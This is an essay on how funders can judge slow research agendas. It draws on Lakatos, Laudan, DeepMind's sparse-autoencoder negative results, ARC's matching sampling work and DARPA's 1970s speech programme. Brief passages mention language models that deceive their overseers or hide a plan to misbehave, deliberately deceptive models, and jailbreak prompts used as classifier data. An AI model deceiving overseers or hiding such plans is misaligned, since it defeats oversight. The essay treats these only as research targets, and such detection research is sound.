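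Lakatos concluded that there had never been a rational reason to eliminate Prout's programme. This is convincing for the hypothesis, which needed no funding to keep in mind, but much less so for the laboratory work. Another fifty years of purifying silver and chlorine would have given the same fractions to more decimal places. Frederick Soddy, one of the discoverers of isotopes, compared the old measurements to the average weight of a collection of bottles, some full and some partly empty. So a funder would not have been wrong to stop paying for purification in 1860, since that work would not have succeeded, but it would have been a mistake to tell everyone else that the question was closed.

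### Predictions and patches

Lakatos used the case to illustrate a general account of research programmes. Each programme has a hard core of claims that its researchers have decided not to give up, and a protective belt of other assumptions that they adjust when a result goes against the programme. For Prout's followers, the core was the rule about whole multiples, and the belt included assumptions about how to obtain a pure sample.

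A good programme also includes a plan for its own development. Newton began with a single point-like planet circling a fixed sun. He then let both bodies move, added more planets and gave them size. He knew the early versions were false, and he knew roughly what would replace them. According to Lakatos, the mathematics of planets with size delayed the *Principia* by more than a decade. A funder who counted publications would have thought Newton had stalled.

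Since researchers expect the early versions to fail, one failure is weak evidence against the programme. Lakatos instead judged a programme by how it changes. He called it progressive if its changes lead to predictions of new facts and some of these come true, and degenerating if its researchers only explain facts after others have found them, or patch the theory to remove a failure. Every change should lead to a new prediction, but experiments had to confirm only an occasional one, so he allowed long gaps between successes.

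By this test, reducing Prout's unit was a patch, because the new rule permitted more weights than the old one and so predicted less. Lakatos still judged the programme progressive overall, because he credited its supporters with overthrowing one accepted theory of purification after another. But he admitted in a footnote that he had tidied up the history. The real Prout denied that there were any exceptions and gave chlorine's weight as exactly 36.

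A mathematical theory of agents may predict no observations, so a funder needs another idea of what counts as new. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) describes one from Lakatos's co-author Elie Zahar, who argued that a familiar fact counts if nobody designed the theory's core to explain it. For example, general relativity accounted for an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for decades, but Einstein had built the theory to solve other problems.

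MIRI's logical induction does fairly well on this version, because most of its proven properties were not designed in. That is evidence that the theory is fertile, but not that it is useful, so a funder would have to record predictions about usefulness separately.

### Feyerabend's objection

Paul Feyerabend, a friend and critic of Lakatos, replied in the same 1970 volume that a programme that seems to be degenerating may be about to recover. Prout's did, and neural networks later did too. Lakatos's standard therefore has practical force only if someone adds a time limit. But if a funder may wait ten years, Feyerabend asked, "why not wait a little longer?" Any limit is arbitrary and cuts off the late successes that Lakatos wanted to protect.

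The four-year limit in the worked example rested on an assumed success rate, and Feyerabend's objection applies wherever nobody can defend such an assumption.

Lakatos answered that Feyerabend had confused judging a programme with telling people what to do. He thought researchers could rationally stay with a degenerating programme even after a rival had overtaken it, as long as they did not deny its poor record. The scores of both sides must be "recorded and publicly displayed at all times". "It is perfectly rational to play a risky game," he wrote, provided the players do not deceive themselves about the risk.

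Lakatos nevertheless advised journals to reject the papers of a degenerating programme and research foundations to refuse it money. He accepted that people would dispute these decisions, which require common sense as well as rules, and wanted researchers to be able to appeal.

This reply works best for people who can carry on without a grant. Prout was a physician, and Stas wrote that he had given the problem "all my leisure". Three people who work full time on an alignment agenda can't continue in private for long if their salaries stop. For them, the foundation's refusal sets the time limit that Feyerabend asked about, and Lakatos never said when a foundation should refuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the dilemma "very much, an open problem" for Lakatos's theory.

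The encyclopedia also describes a case that embarrassed Lakatos's circle. In 1974 his student Peter Urbach, with his active help, judged that research explaining group differences in IQ scores by environment was degenerating compared with research explaining them by heredity. Thirteen years later, James Flynn published evidence that scores had risen too much from one generation to the next for heredity to explain, and the environmental programme took the lead. Urbach may have read the record correctly in 1974, but a funder who had closed the programme because of his verdict would have regretted it.

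### Accepting a theory and working on it

Deciding how long to fund a slow theory is easier if the funder separates accepting the theory from pursuing it. The philosopher Larry Laudan argued in 1977 that scientists accept a theory when they treat it as true and pursue it when they decide to work on it, and that the two need different standards. *Scientific Promise* (Fischer 2026) traces the debate that followed. If scientists worked only on well-supported theories, no new theory could ever gain support. A reviewer can therefore think an agenda is probably wrong and still want a few people to pursue it. Open Philanthropy took roughly this position on MIRI in 2017.

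Laudan judged whether a line of research was worth pursuing by its rate of progress, meaning how many new problems it solved in a given time. When John Dalton proposed his atomic theory, an older theory of chemical attraction explained far more, but Dalton's quickly gave chemists many new quantities to measure.

This test has several faults when applied to a stalled minority agenda, and Fischer discusses most of them. A new theory has no record yet. The past rate may not continue, and the answer depends on the period chosen. Particle physics looks slow if measured from the discovery of the Higgs boson in 2012, but very successful over a century. A neglected line of work looks slow because few people work on it.

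A funder can correct for the last fault by dividing the rate at which an agenda solves problems by its number of staff. Suppose a mainstream agenda with 500 people solves 80 problems a year, while a group of three solves one every two years. The first is 160 times as fast, but both need about six person-years per problem. The correction still requires agreement on what counts as a problem and how much each one matters, which supporters and critics of an agenda seldom reach.

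Other philosophers have looked for signs of promise that appear before a theory has a track record. Dunja Šešelja and Christian Straßer ask whether a theory could become coherent and explain a lot if people developed it, and whether it comes with a method for working through its current problems. Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift did well on the first test because a single claim could explain both the matching coastlines and the similar fossils on different continents. A funder can apply the second test by asking a theory team what it will try next if a particular lemma turns out to be false, and a team with a programme should have a specific answer.

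Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, treat pursuit as an economic decision in which evaluators weigh the knowledge a project may produce against its costs. They ask evaluators to make trade-offs consistent with their judgements of comparable cases, though they don't expect this to yield a number. A funder could check its consistency by asking how it treated similar agendas. They also describe projects that would be informative whatever happened. Before 2012, physicists expected to learn a great deal from the Large Hadron Collider whether they found the Higgs boson or ruled it out. An alignment team could design some milestones this way. For example, it could try to settle whether a certain kind of guarantee is possible, so that an impossibility proof would also count as a result.

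Jamie Shaw is more sceptical. He argues that for research without a practical deadline, funders might as well treat all proposals as equally promising. He cites studies that compare reviewers' scores with later success, measured for example by citations. The scores have some power to predict success less than five years ahead, but none in the longer term. Shaw exempts "urgent" research, such as work on a vaccine during a pandemic.

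Alignment theory fits neither category well, because it may have a deadline as tight as a vaccine's while its results are as hard to predict as those of basic physics. Fischer rejects Shaw's division because he thinks success is easier to predict when researchers respond to a clearly stated need, whatever the deadline. He adds that basic research also has deadlines, since a field that pauses may lose the people who know how to do the work. That risk is severe for an agenda with fewer than ten staff.

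There may be no general formula for how long a slow theory deserves. *Experiment and the Pursuit of Ugly Models* (2025) argues that the right criteria depend on the state of a field, and that novelty and testability matter in particle physics because of its current state.

### When reviewers share no standards

The word "pre-paradigmatic" goes back to the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. Kuhn held that researchers in a mature science share a paradigm, a model achievement that shows them which problems matter and what a solution looks like. Before a field has a paradigm, rival schools argue about its foundations. Kuhn complained that unless Lakatos gave criteria that people could use at the time, he had told them "nothing at all". Lakatos replied that he had given such criteria, but he conceded that people may disagree about whether a fact is new. In a pre-paradigmatic field they may disagree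 about nearly every entry in the record, because a result that one school considers deep can seem irrelevant to another.

Feyerabend thought Kuhn had drawn too sharp a line between a stage of puzzle-solving and a stage of arguing about foundations. In his view, the two always go on side by side. Work on logical uncertainty supports him, since outsiders, whatever they thought of the agenda, could check MIRI's algorithm against properties that earlier writers had asked for. A funder can look for such puzzles inside a disputed agenda and send the work on them to outside reviewers.

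### A record without a date

A funder can apply this debate by having the research team keep a running record. Before each phase of work, the team uses its core ideas to predict results that critics do not already expect, and writes those predictions down. Afterwards, it notes which predictions succeeded, what it changed, and whether each change produced a new prediction or only accounted for a failed one. Critics can add their own reading of each entry, which preserves the right of appeal that Lakatos wanted.

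In 1860, the record for Prout's hypothesis would have listed successes with carbon and oxygen, a failure with chlorine, two reductions of the unit and no new kind of prediction. A funder could have used that record to justify refusing money for more purification, but could not have learned from it that the explanation was about fifty years away or that it would come from physics. A funder that wants a date for stopping has to base it on other facts, such as what another year costs, what else the money could fund, and when an answer would come too late to be useful.

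## Tests set by researchers themselves: sparse autoencoders and the Alignment Research Center

Open Philanthropy relied on outside reviewers to judge MIRI's theory, and the two sides never agreed on a result that would settle their disagreement. Researchers can also set such a test for their own work. An interpretability team at Google DeepMind did so for sparse autoencoders, a tool for interpreting what happens inside a language model. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit led by Paul Christiano, one of the advisors who had reviewed MIRI's papers, has tried to do the same for a mathematical theory of neural networks. DeepMind's team could use a practical task that already had a good solution, but ARC's work was too abstract for that, so ARC had to invent a task first.

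### What a sparse autoencoder does

A language model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, called activations, and recomputes the list at every layer. People can rarely interpret a single number in the list. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that converts the list into a much longer one in which nearly every entry is zero, then rebuilds the original from the few nonzero entries. It is trained to rebuild the list accurately while using few entries at once. Researchers call the entries in the longer list latents, and some of DeepMind's autoencoders had 131,000 of them. Researchers hope that each latent becomes active for one concept, such as question marks or violence.

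Researchers don't have to name the concepts beforehand, so a sparse autoencoder might reveal some they hadn't thought to look for, which made the method attractive for safety. If a model were deceiving its overseers, a latent for deception might reveal it even when the model's answers looked fine. Some researchers hoped to get a complete list of a model's concepts, which they could then check for dangerous ones.

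Nobody knows the true concepts inside a language model, so researchers could not directly check whether a sparse autoencoder had found them. They could measure how well it rebuilt the model's activations and how sensible its latents looked, but good scores on both would not prove that it had found the concepts the model uses. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, therefore looked for indirect evidence. They reasoned that if autoencoders were ever going to help with something as hard as detecting deception, they should already be useful for easier tasks. The team wanted a task that it could score objectively, that other people cared about, and on which it expected autoencoders to have an advantage.

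### DeepMind's test on harmful requests

The task was to tell from a model's activations whether a user was asking for something harmful. The baseline was a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the activations and classifies the prompt as harmful if the sum is high enough. Researchers fit the weights to labelled examples, which is quick and takes little compute.

Smith and colleagues expected the linear probe to do better on prompts similar to its training examples, but thought the autoencoder might do better on unfamiliar ones. A linear probe can pick up any pattern in the activations, including ones that appear in the training data only by chance. A probe limited to a few of the autoencoder's latents should have to rely on relevant concepts, such as danger or violence, which should carry over to new prompts.

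The team used Gemma 2, an open Google model with 9 billion parameters. They had 4,046 prompts for training, 1,014 similar ones for checking, and 3,850 unfamiliar ones from other datasets. Some harmful prompts contained a jailbreak, which is wording designed to make a model comply. The team used four jailbreaks in training and kept two others for the unfamiliar set. They also built harmless requests around harmful text. A training prompt might ask how many words a harmful request contained, and an unfamiliar one might ask the model to repeat the request in capitals.

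Each score below is the chance that a classifier ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1.

| Classifier | Familiar prompts | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the activations | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| A single latent | Failed to fit the training set | Worse than the linear probe, though the best one came close in some cases |
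| About 20 latents | Nearly perfect | Distinctly worse than the linear probe |
| Linear probe on the rebuilt activations | About 0.002 lower than on the originals | 0.048 lower than on the originals |

The team had predicted the opposite. The last row suggests one reason. The autoencoder lost some information when it rebuilt the activations, and the loss mattered most on unfamiliar prompts. The team also worried that the test was unfair to the autoencoders because they had not been trained on the model's chat replies. Further training on chats helped, but closed only about half the gap.

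The autoencoders did help in one way, by revealing that the harmless training prompts included questions while the harmful ones were all instructions, so a classifier could have scored well by looking for question marks. The team removed such differences before the comparison, which probably helped the linear probe as well.

After this and similar results elsewhere, the team gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority and moved to other interpretability work, such as comparing models and studying models that researchers had deliberately made deceptive. It said it might return if it found an especially important and tractable direction, or if someone made significant progress on the method's core problems. It also suspected the field had invested too much in the method.

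### How much one failed task can show

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected that the test did not measure what the team wanted to know. He argued that even an autoencoder that split activations perfectly into human concepts might not beat a linear probe. He thought the experiment instead tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts.

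Another commenter pointed out that a linear probe is almost ideal for finding a concept that people have already defined and labelled. The autoencoder may have found the model's representation of harmful intent, which could differ slightly from the definition used in the datasets. On this view, a fairer test would be to predict what the model does next, such as whether it will refuse.

Smith and colleagues partly agreed, writing that they had become less sure that even an ideal autoencoder should win. Harmful intent might not be a simple combination of concepts, which would be a basic problem with the method. Alternatively, their autoencoders might have learned the right concepts badly, which might be fixable. The experiment could not distinguish between these explanations.

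Neel Nanda, one of the team, replied to Marks that this experiment was only part of why he had changed his mind. Several attempts at practical tasks had failed, the method had shown many technical flaws, and the few successes seemed niche or contrived. He argued that if autoencoders were as good as people hoped, good uses should not be so hard to find.

An invented example shows how both men could be right. Suppose a valuable method has a 30% chance of winning such a comparison and a poor one has a 5% chance. Someone who starts out 50% confident that a method is valuable should drop to 42% after one failure and 23% after four. The calculation treats the failures as independent, which they rarely are, but it shows how a team can reasonably continue after one bad result and still change course after several.

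In the most similar study, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and Engels (2025) tested autoencoder probes with little data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and unfamiliar examples. The autoencoders sometimes won on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods gave no consistent gain. They also helped find flaws in datasets, but simpler tools worked just as well. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers wrote that they were "initially tricked" by promising results that disappeared once they looked hard for a strong competing method. Their negative result is more credible because they had wanted autoencoders to win.

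Marks still thought the method could be useful where researchers lack the data to train a probe. In earlier work, he and his colleagues had a classifier that guessed people's professions partly from their gender. They found the latents related to gender and switched them off, without needing examples that separated gender from profession. He later acknowledged that deleting gendered words also worked well, so the task had been easier than he thought.

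The case against the ambitious version of the method has since grown. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, tested the method on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of the four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of those features, even though they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. This test doesn't require agreement on which practical task is fair, but artificial data may differ from a real model's activations.

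In late 2026 sparse autoencoders therefore look more useful for exploring models and datasets than for fully explaining what a model is thinking. Even Marks was content to treat them as a sophisticated way of grouping activations. DeepMind's team doubted whether models have a definite set of true concepts to find, and thought a decent approximation might be enough for goals such as detecting deception. Later in 2025 Nanda and others at the lab argued for a more practical approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

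### How ARC arrived at a test

ARC began with a problem it called eliciting latent knowledge, which had no obvious experiment. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (eregis, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts camera footage in order to prevent bank robberies. If a burglar tampers with the camera, the model may predict normal-looking footage even though, on some level, it has worked out that the bank is being robbed. The problem is how to get the model to report the robbery. eregis found this philosophically sensible but struggled to think of experiments on current models.

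ARC then turned to heuristic explanations, which are mathematical accounts of why a network behaves as it does that need not be as certain as a proof. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes the aim as combining interpretability with formal verification, the use of proofs to check that software is correct. An algorithm would use the explanation to predict the network's behaviour, so no person would have to understand it, and it could be as large as the network itself.

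The Alignment Research Center (ARC) admitted in *Competing with sampling* (2025) that for years it had no standard for deciding whether such predictions were good enough. It chose random sampling as the standard, which means running the network on many random inputs and averaging the results. Sampling works well for most purposes but badly for rare disasters. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if three independent conditions hold, each with a chance of one in a million. The chance of catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸, and an evaluator would need about 10¹⁸ runs to see one. Someone who knew the structure could estimate the probability of each condition with a million runs and multiply the three results, using about three million runs in all. ARC hopes eventually to train models to reduce such estimates, so that they avoid disasters that never occurred in training.

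ARC named its target the matching sampling principle. If someone averages N random runs of a network, the expected squared error is the variance of one run divided by N. The principle is a conjecture that every type of network has an estimating algorithm that does at least as well. For each setting of the network's weights, there must be an explanation, not much longer than the weights themselves, with which the algorithm meets three conditions for every N:

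- It takes no longer than N runs of the network, up to a constant factor.
- Its expected squared error is no larger than that of N random runs.
- It is "mechanistic", meaning that it reasons from the network's structure and never assumes that untested inputs behave like tested ones.

The first version of ARC's test had a loophole, because the explanation could simply state the answer. The corrected version requires the algorithm to answer more randomly chosen variants of the question than the explanation has room to list. ARC also wants a more practical test in which finding the explanation takes about as long as training the network.

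Anyone can check the first two conditions with a computer. The third is less clear because ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic" and gives an example instead. Suppose an explanation suggests that a network's average output is zero, but the network outputs 1 on each of 100 tested inputs. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic algorithm would treat only those 100 inputs as exceptions, unless the explanation gave a reason to expect the same output on other inputs.

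### A small example

An example network has two inputs, x and y, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Its first layer computes a = max(0, 3x + 4y) and b = max(0, 5x). Its output is max(0, a − b). The task is to find the average output without running the network.

The first layer's averages are easy to calculate. Both 3x + 4y and 5x follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 5, so a and b each have an average of 5/√(2π), or about 1.99. Sampling would need about 85,000 runs to estimate either average with a typical error of 0.01.

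The output is harder because a − b does not follow a normal distribution. A simple approach is to assume that it does, and that a and b are independent, which gives 1.65. But a and b both depend on x, so they tend to be large together, which makes their difference smaller. Accounting for this gives 1.13. The true answer is 0.89. The second estimate is still too high because a and b are both zero 35% of the time, which no normal distribution can reproduce.

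| Method | Estimate of the average output | Random runs needed for a similar error |
|---|---|---|
| Treat a and b as independent, and a − b as normal | 1.65 | 6 |
| Also allow for the link between a and b | 1.13 | 56 |
| Exact calculation | 0.89 | No number is enough |

ARC's main method improves on the second row by tracking statistics called cumulants from one layer to the next. The first cumulants are averages, the second are variances and covariances, and higher ones measure departures from a normal distribution. Tracking each extra order makes the estimate more accurate in a wide network but takes more computing. The method suits wide networks because each neuron adds up inputs from many others, which brings the sums closer to a normal distribution.

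### Results on random networks

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) reports ARC's main result so far. MLPs, or multilayer perceptrons, are simple networks in which every neuron feeds into every neuron of the next layer. The networks in the paper had random weights, as networks do before training. For a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error, the team proved that its method estimates the expected output with less computation than sampling, by a factor proportional to the network's width. The proof covers only a simplified class of neurons, but the experiments used a standard type.

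For networks 256 neurons wide, the best versions of the method were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling when the network had two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times as efficient when it had four. With eight layers, the most detailed versions began to do worse than sampling. The method did especially well on rare events. Using about as much computation as 5,695 random runs, it estimated probabilities near one in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%. Sampling with the same computation would usually have found no such event.

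These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but ARC's current software spends most of its running time on steps that barely affect the count. Wu and colleagues expect better programming to fix this. The guarantees apply only to random weights, which is a more serious limit. When the team used its estimates to train a small network, the method worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training.

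The Alignment Research Center (ARC) then offered outsiders prizes for improving on its methods, which it said broke down as networks got deeper (*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, 2026). Contestants could use any method, including sampling, although ARC strongly expected that the best possible algorithm would not use sampling. AIcrowd, the company that ran the contest, said the final ranking would use networks that no contestant had seen.

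The first phase used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, and sampling did better than ARC had hoped. jamesrahenry, a security engineer who placed 133rd of 311 on the public ranking, reported in *predicting a network without running* (2026) that carefully designed sampling was ahead of purely analytic methods. One team found that the standard analytic method would have placed only about fifth even if every approximation in it were replaced with the exact value, which no contestant could do in practice.

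In his own tests, analytic methods lost their advantage at about 24 layers in networks 64 neurons wide, but only beyond 48 layers in networks 1,024 wide. The second phase, which closed on 17 October, used networks 1,024 neurons wide and only 16 layers deep, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. That shape favours ARC's approach. An analytic method that wins there is useful, but its win would be weaker evidence for the principle than a win in the first phase would have been.

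Losing the first phase counts against the mechanistic algorithms that people have tried, but it does not refute the principle either, because a better algorithm may exist.

### Results on trained networks

Trained networks have structure that networks with random weights lack, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) ultimately needs to explain that structure. ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) presents a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. Many of them find the position of the second-largest number in a list.

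The smallest model that ARC discussed has 10 parameters and compares two numbers. ARC worked out from the weights that the model's answer depends on the sign of a formula, and that the formula is correct except when the two numbers are almost equal. Two coefficients that should be identical differ by about one part in 2,048, which implies an error rate of about 1 in 13,000 (1 in 2π × 2,048), very close to the measured rate. The calculation took a few operations, while sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

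| Parameters | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | ARC's progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | Nearly 100% | Fully explained; far more efficient than sampling |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less explained; roughly matches sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Partly explained; no estimate that matches sampling |

In the largest of the three networks, ARC found that one neuron roughly tracks the highest number so far, excluding the latest, and that several others do related jobs. But it could not explain most of the 16 neurons or use what it knew to estimate the network's accuracy well. It said that matching sampling on this network would be a major breakthrough, and challenged others to do it. The network is far smaller than the largest language models, which have trillions of parameters.

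### What would make ARC give up

Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC* (Christiano 2026), he gave ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI becomes broadly better than humans and makes its researchers' work obsolete. He thought ARC's work was worth doing because he saw a 20–30% chance that existing alignment methods would break down before then. ARC was hiring and expected to grow quickly.

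He divided the agenda into two bets. The first is that every regular behaviour of a computation has a good explanation, which he considers very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour was, which he gives less than even odds. Gradient descent, the standard training method, finds very complex behaviours in neural networks. ARC needs a similar search that can find explanations for those behaviours with similar effort.

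Christiano called this a "specific and falsifiable technical bet" and said that if ARC fails, there is a significant chance it will know within 6 to 12 months. That is unusually soon for a theoretical agenda, but the forecast does not commit ARC to stopping. He gave his clearest condition in a reply to a reader, writing that ARC is prepared to give up on a method that does not scale as well as training. This condition applies to one method at a time, so ARC could abandon several and still keep the agenda.

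The Alignment Research Center (ARC) does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to identify structure in a computation and use it to improve an estimate. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), ARC researcher Michael Winer wrote that continued failure to find good small examples would be "a huge red flag" for this larger part of the plan. He did not say how long the failure would have to continue.

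Matching sampling would not complete ARC's plan. Winer lists other parts that ARC has hardly started, including how to handle real-world data and how to define the behaviour it wants from a model. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (Matolcsi 2025), by a former ARC researcher, warns that an explanation of why a model performs well might leave out a hidden plan to misbehave, because such a plan does not improve performance. A researcher who has since returned to ARC replied in 2026 that ARC's answers to such questions are now much clearer and bolder, though not necessarily more comforting.

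### When a self-set test is informative

A funder learns little from a test that almost any agenda would pass, so the choice of competing method matters a lot. Autoencoders would have looked like a success if DeepMind's team had compared them with guessing. Both groups instead chose a competing method that was easy to run but hard to beat. A funder learns just as little from a test that almost every agenda would fail, and Marks objected that DeepMind's came close to this. Before the work starts, a funder can ask supporters and critics how likely a good version of the agenda would be to pass. If both say it is not very likely, the team needs a different test.

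Researchers should also publish the test before anyone knows the result. Smith and colleagues described their prediction only when they reported that it had failed. Readers can believe them because the failure was unwelcome, but a success reported this way would have deserved more suspicion. ARC published its principle and its 432-parameter challenge in advance. But its target had no deadline, unlike the numerical targets that the American defence research agency DARPA has set for its programmes. The contest's second phase also moved to networks that suited ARC better.

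It is harder to design a test whose failure would count against the whole agenda. When autoencoders performed worse than linear probes, DeepMind's team could reasonably drop the technique and keep studying the inside of models, because interpretability does not depend on autoencoders. ARC's agenda depends on its second bet, so a useful test would target that bet rather than any one algorithm.

ARC has already published most of what such a test would need. Along with the 432-parameter network, it released five others with the same design and said that a good method should work on them too. A funder could ask for a single automated method that, by the end of 2027, matches sampling on all six networks and takes no longer to find its explanations than the networks took to train. ARC might object, perhaps rightly, that the date is too early or the networks are badly chosen. It would have to say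 so now and propose another test, because after a failure it could always blame the latest algorithm rather than the agenda.

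## DARPA's milestones and the speech programme of 1971 to 1976

DARPA, the US defence research agency, has for decades used tests with set dates, like the one suggested for ARC. It pays outside companies and universities to do all its research. In 1971 it began paying several teams to build, within five years, a computer system that could understand continuous speech. One team met the target on time, but DARPA still ended the programme.

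### How DARPA runs a programme

Each DARPA programme has a manager, who usually stays at the agency for three to five years. George Heilmeier, DARPA's director in the mid-1970s, drew up a set of questions for people who propose projects. DARPA's *The Heilmeier Catechism* lists eight, which come to this:

1. What is the project trying to do, in words free of jargon?
2. How do people do it today, and where does current practice fall short?
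3. What is new about the approach, and why should it work?
4. Who cares, and what would change if it succeeded?
5. What could go wrong?
6. What will it cost?
7. How many years will it need?
8. "What are the mid-term and final 'exams' to check for success?"

To answer the eighth question, a proposer has to describe success before there are any results to defend. The answer must include two exams, so DARPA also has a planned opportunity to stop halfway.

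A DARPA programme usually runs in phases, and each phase ends in a go/no-go test, a stage gate with a pass mark that everyone knows in advance. DARPA often starts several teams on the same problem and keeps fewer of them for the next phase. If one team fails where another succeeds, DARPA learns that the problem can be solved.

Short terms for programme managers make it easier to stop a project, since a new manager has no earlier choice to defend. But they also mean a project can lose its sponsor for reasons unrelated to its results. A theory agenda that needs ten years would outlast two or three managers.

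### The targets of 1971

The speech programme began before Heilmeier arrived, and it already had clear numerical targets for judging its final results. A study group led by the computer scientist Allen Newell had proposed these targets for a five-year effort. In *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*, Raj Reddy compared them with the results of Harpy, the most successful system his group at Carnegie Mellon University built.

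| Requirement | Target set in 1971 | Harpy in 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1,000 words | 1,011 words |
| Speakers | Many, with slight tuning for each | Three men and two women, with 20–30 training sentences each |
| Task | One constrained task with an artificial grammar | Questions about a collection of documents |
| Semantic errors | Under 10% | 5% |
| Computing per second of speech | About 300 million instructions | 28 million instructions |

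A semantic error was one where the system got the meaning of a sentence wrong, so mishearing a small word did not count if it did not change the meaning. The speech had to be connected, without pauses between words, and almost nobody had experience with such systems in 1971. Reddy called the plan "highly ambitious".

DARPA hired five main contractors: Carnegie Mellon, Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN), Lincoln Laboratory, the System Development Corporation and SRI International. Four more groups supplied specialist knowledge, according to a DARPA officer's talk in NASA's workshop proceedings, *Voice Technology for Interactive Real-Time Command/Control Systems Application* (1977). By the final demonstration in September 1976, four systems remained, two of them from Carnegie Mellon.

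### What a mid-term exam would have found

Reddy, at Carnegie Mellon, estimated that a speech system involved 10 to 15 design decisions with three to ten options each, and thought that nobody could judge one decision apart from the rest. So his group built a series of complete systems that it expected to throw away, rather than spending five years perfecting one design.

The group demonstrated the first, Hearsay-I, in June 1972. It got 69% of sentences wrong over a range of tasks. The second, Dragon, followed in April 1974 and got 51% wrong, but took roughly five to ten times as much computing.

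A reviewer in 1974 who drew a straight line through those two results would have projected about 27% for September 1976, far above the 10% limit. The comparison is a little unfair to the early systems, because these figures include any mistake in a sentence, while the target covered only mistakes in meaning. Even so, a strict midterm review based on distance from the target could easily have ended the work that produced Harpy.

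The group had two working systems with different strengths, and it could test which design choices explained the difference. This was a better argument for continuing than its error rates. Bruce Lowerre did this testing in his doctoral thesis, *The Harpy speech recognition system* (1976), and Harpy was the result. A mid-term exam for an uncertain project should give credit for this kind of knowledge. The examiner can ask the team where its errors come from and which experiment would reduce them.

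### How Harpy worked

Most of the preparation took place before anyone spoke:

1. The researchers wrote a grammar that defined every sentence the system would accept.
2. A program replaced each word with its possible pronunciations and adjusted the sounds where two words meet.
3. The program joined all of this into one network. Each path through the network was one way of pronouncing one permitted sentence.
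4. When someone spoke, Harpy divided the sound into short segments and compared each segment with stored samples of that speaker's voice.
5. Harpy moved through the network from left to right and scored the paths by how well they matched. At each step it kept the best path and the near misses, and dropped the rest.

The last step is called beam search. Suppose the first word of a question sounds slightly more like "who" than "do", and nothing like "list". Harpy drops "list" and keeps the other two. The second word sounds like "any". The grammar permits questions that begin "do any", but none that begin "who any", so Harpy selects "do". It doesn't have to go back and correct the first word, because it kept both possibilities until it had processed the second.

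Dragon had followed every path in its network, which guaranteed that it would find the best match. Harpy had no such guarantee. If noise made the correct path look bad early on, Harpy could drop it and could not recover it. But dropping paths meant that Harpy needed far less computing, and it rarely lost the right answer.

### The narrow grammar

Harpy's grammar allowed an average of about 33 words at each point in a sentence, a figure known as the branching factor. That leaves about 1.3 billion possible six-word sentences, compared with about 10¹⁸ if any of the 1,011 words could appear at every point. If a speaker said a sentence outside Harpy's network, the system could only match it to a permitted sentence that sounded similar.

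Critics argued that Harpy had met the target by exploiting a narrow grammar and had made much less progress on understanding ordinary speech. The other systems' results support this criticism.

| System | Team | Sentences misunderstood | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | Carnegie Mellon | 5% | Simple |
| Hearsay-II | Carnegie Mellon | 16% | The same as Harpy's |
| Hearsay-II | Carnegie Mellon | 26% | More complex |
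| HWIM | BBN | About half | Fairly general, with a high branching factor |
| SDC's system | System Development Corporation | About three quarters | Its own |

The two rows for Hearsay-II are the best evidence, because the system and the vocabulary stayed the same. A harder grammar raised its semantic errors from 16% to 26%, and the share of sentences with any error from 16% to 42%. These tests used about 100 sentences from the system's training data, so new sentences might have been harder. *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, a later account by Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, reported that the system interpreted 90% of test sentences correctly.

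The teams had also chosen different tasks. For instance, users asked BBN's system about travel plans and budgets, and asked Harpy about documents. Nobody can tell from the final scores how much of Harpy's lead came from a better design and how much from an easier task.

Harpy was within the rules, because the study group had explicitly allowed an artificial grammar and a constrained task. But the group had set a minimum vocabulary size and no minimum difficulty for the grammar, although both affected how hard the task was, so a team that chose a more natural grammar made its own score worse. DARPA could have avoided this by giving every team the same sentences or by requiring a minimum branching factor.

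The requirement for many speakers had a similar weakness. Harpy stored separate sound samples for each speaker. On the simpler task of recognising strings of digits, its word error rate was 2% with individual samples and 7% across 20 speakers with one set of samples for everyone. Telephone audio raised the error rate to as much as 11%.

### Why DARPA ended the programme

DARPA did not fund a follow-on programme. In its statement to Congress for fiscal year 1978, it listed speech understanding among the programmes it had terminated.

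Changes at the top of the agency probably mattered as much as the scores. By 1975 Heilmeier was pressing AI researchers to work on problems of direct military value. Evaluators of the speech programme complained that it had no link to an application that the armed services would take over and pay for. The statement to Congress contains an early version of his catechism, with four questions, including one about what difference success would make and another about cost and "key milestones". The speech programme had excellent milestones but a poor case for what difference success would make.

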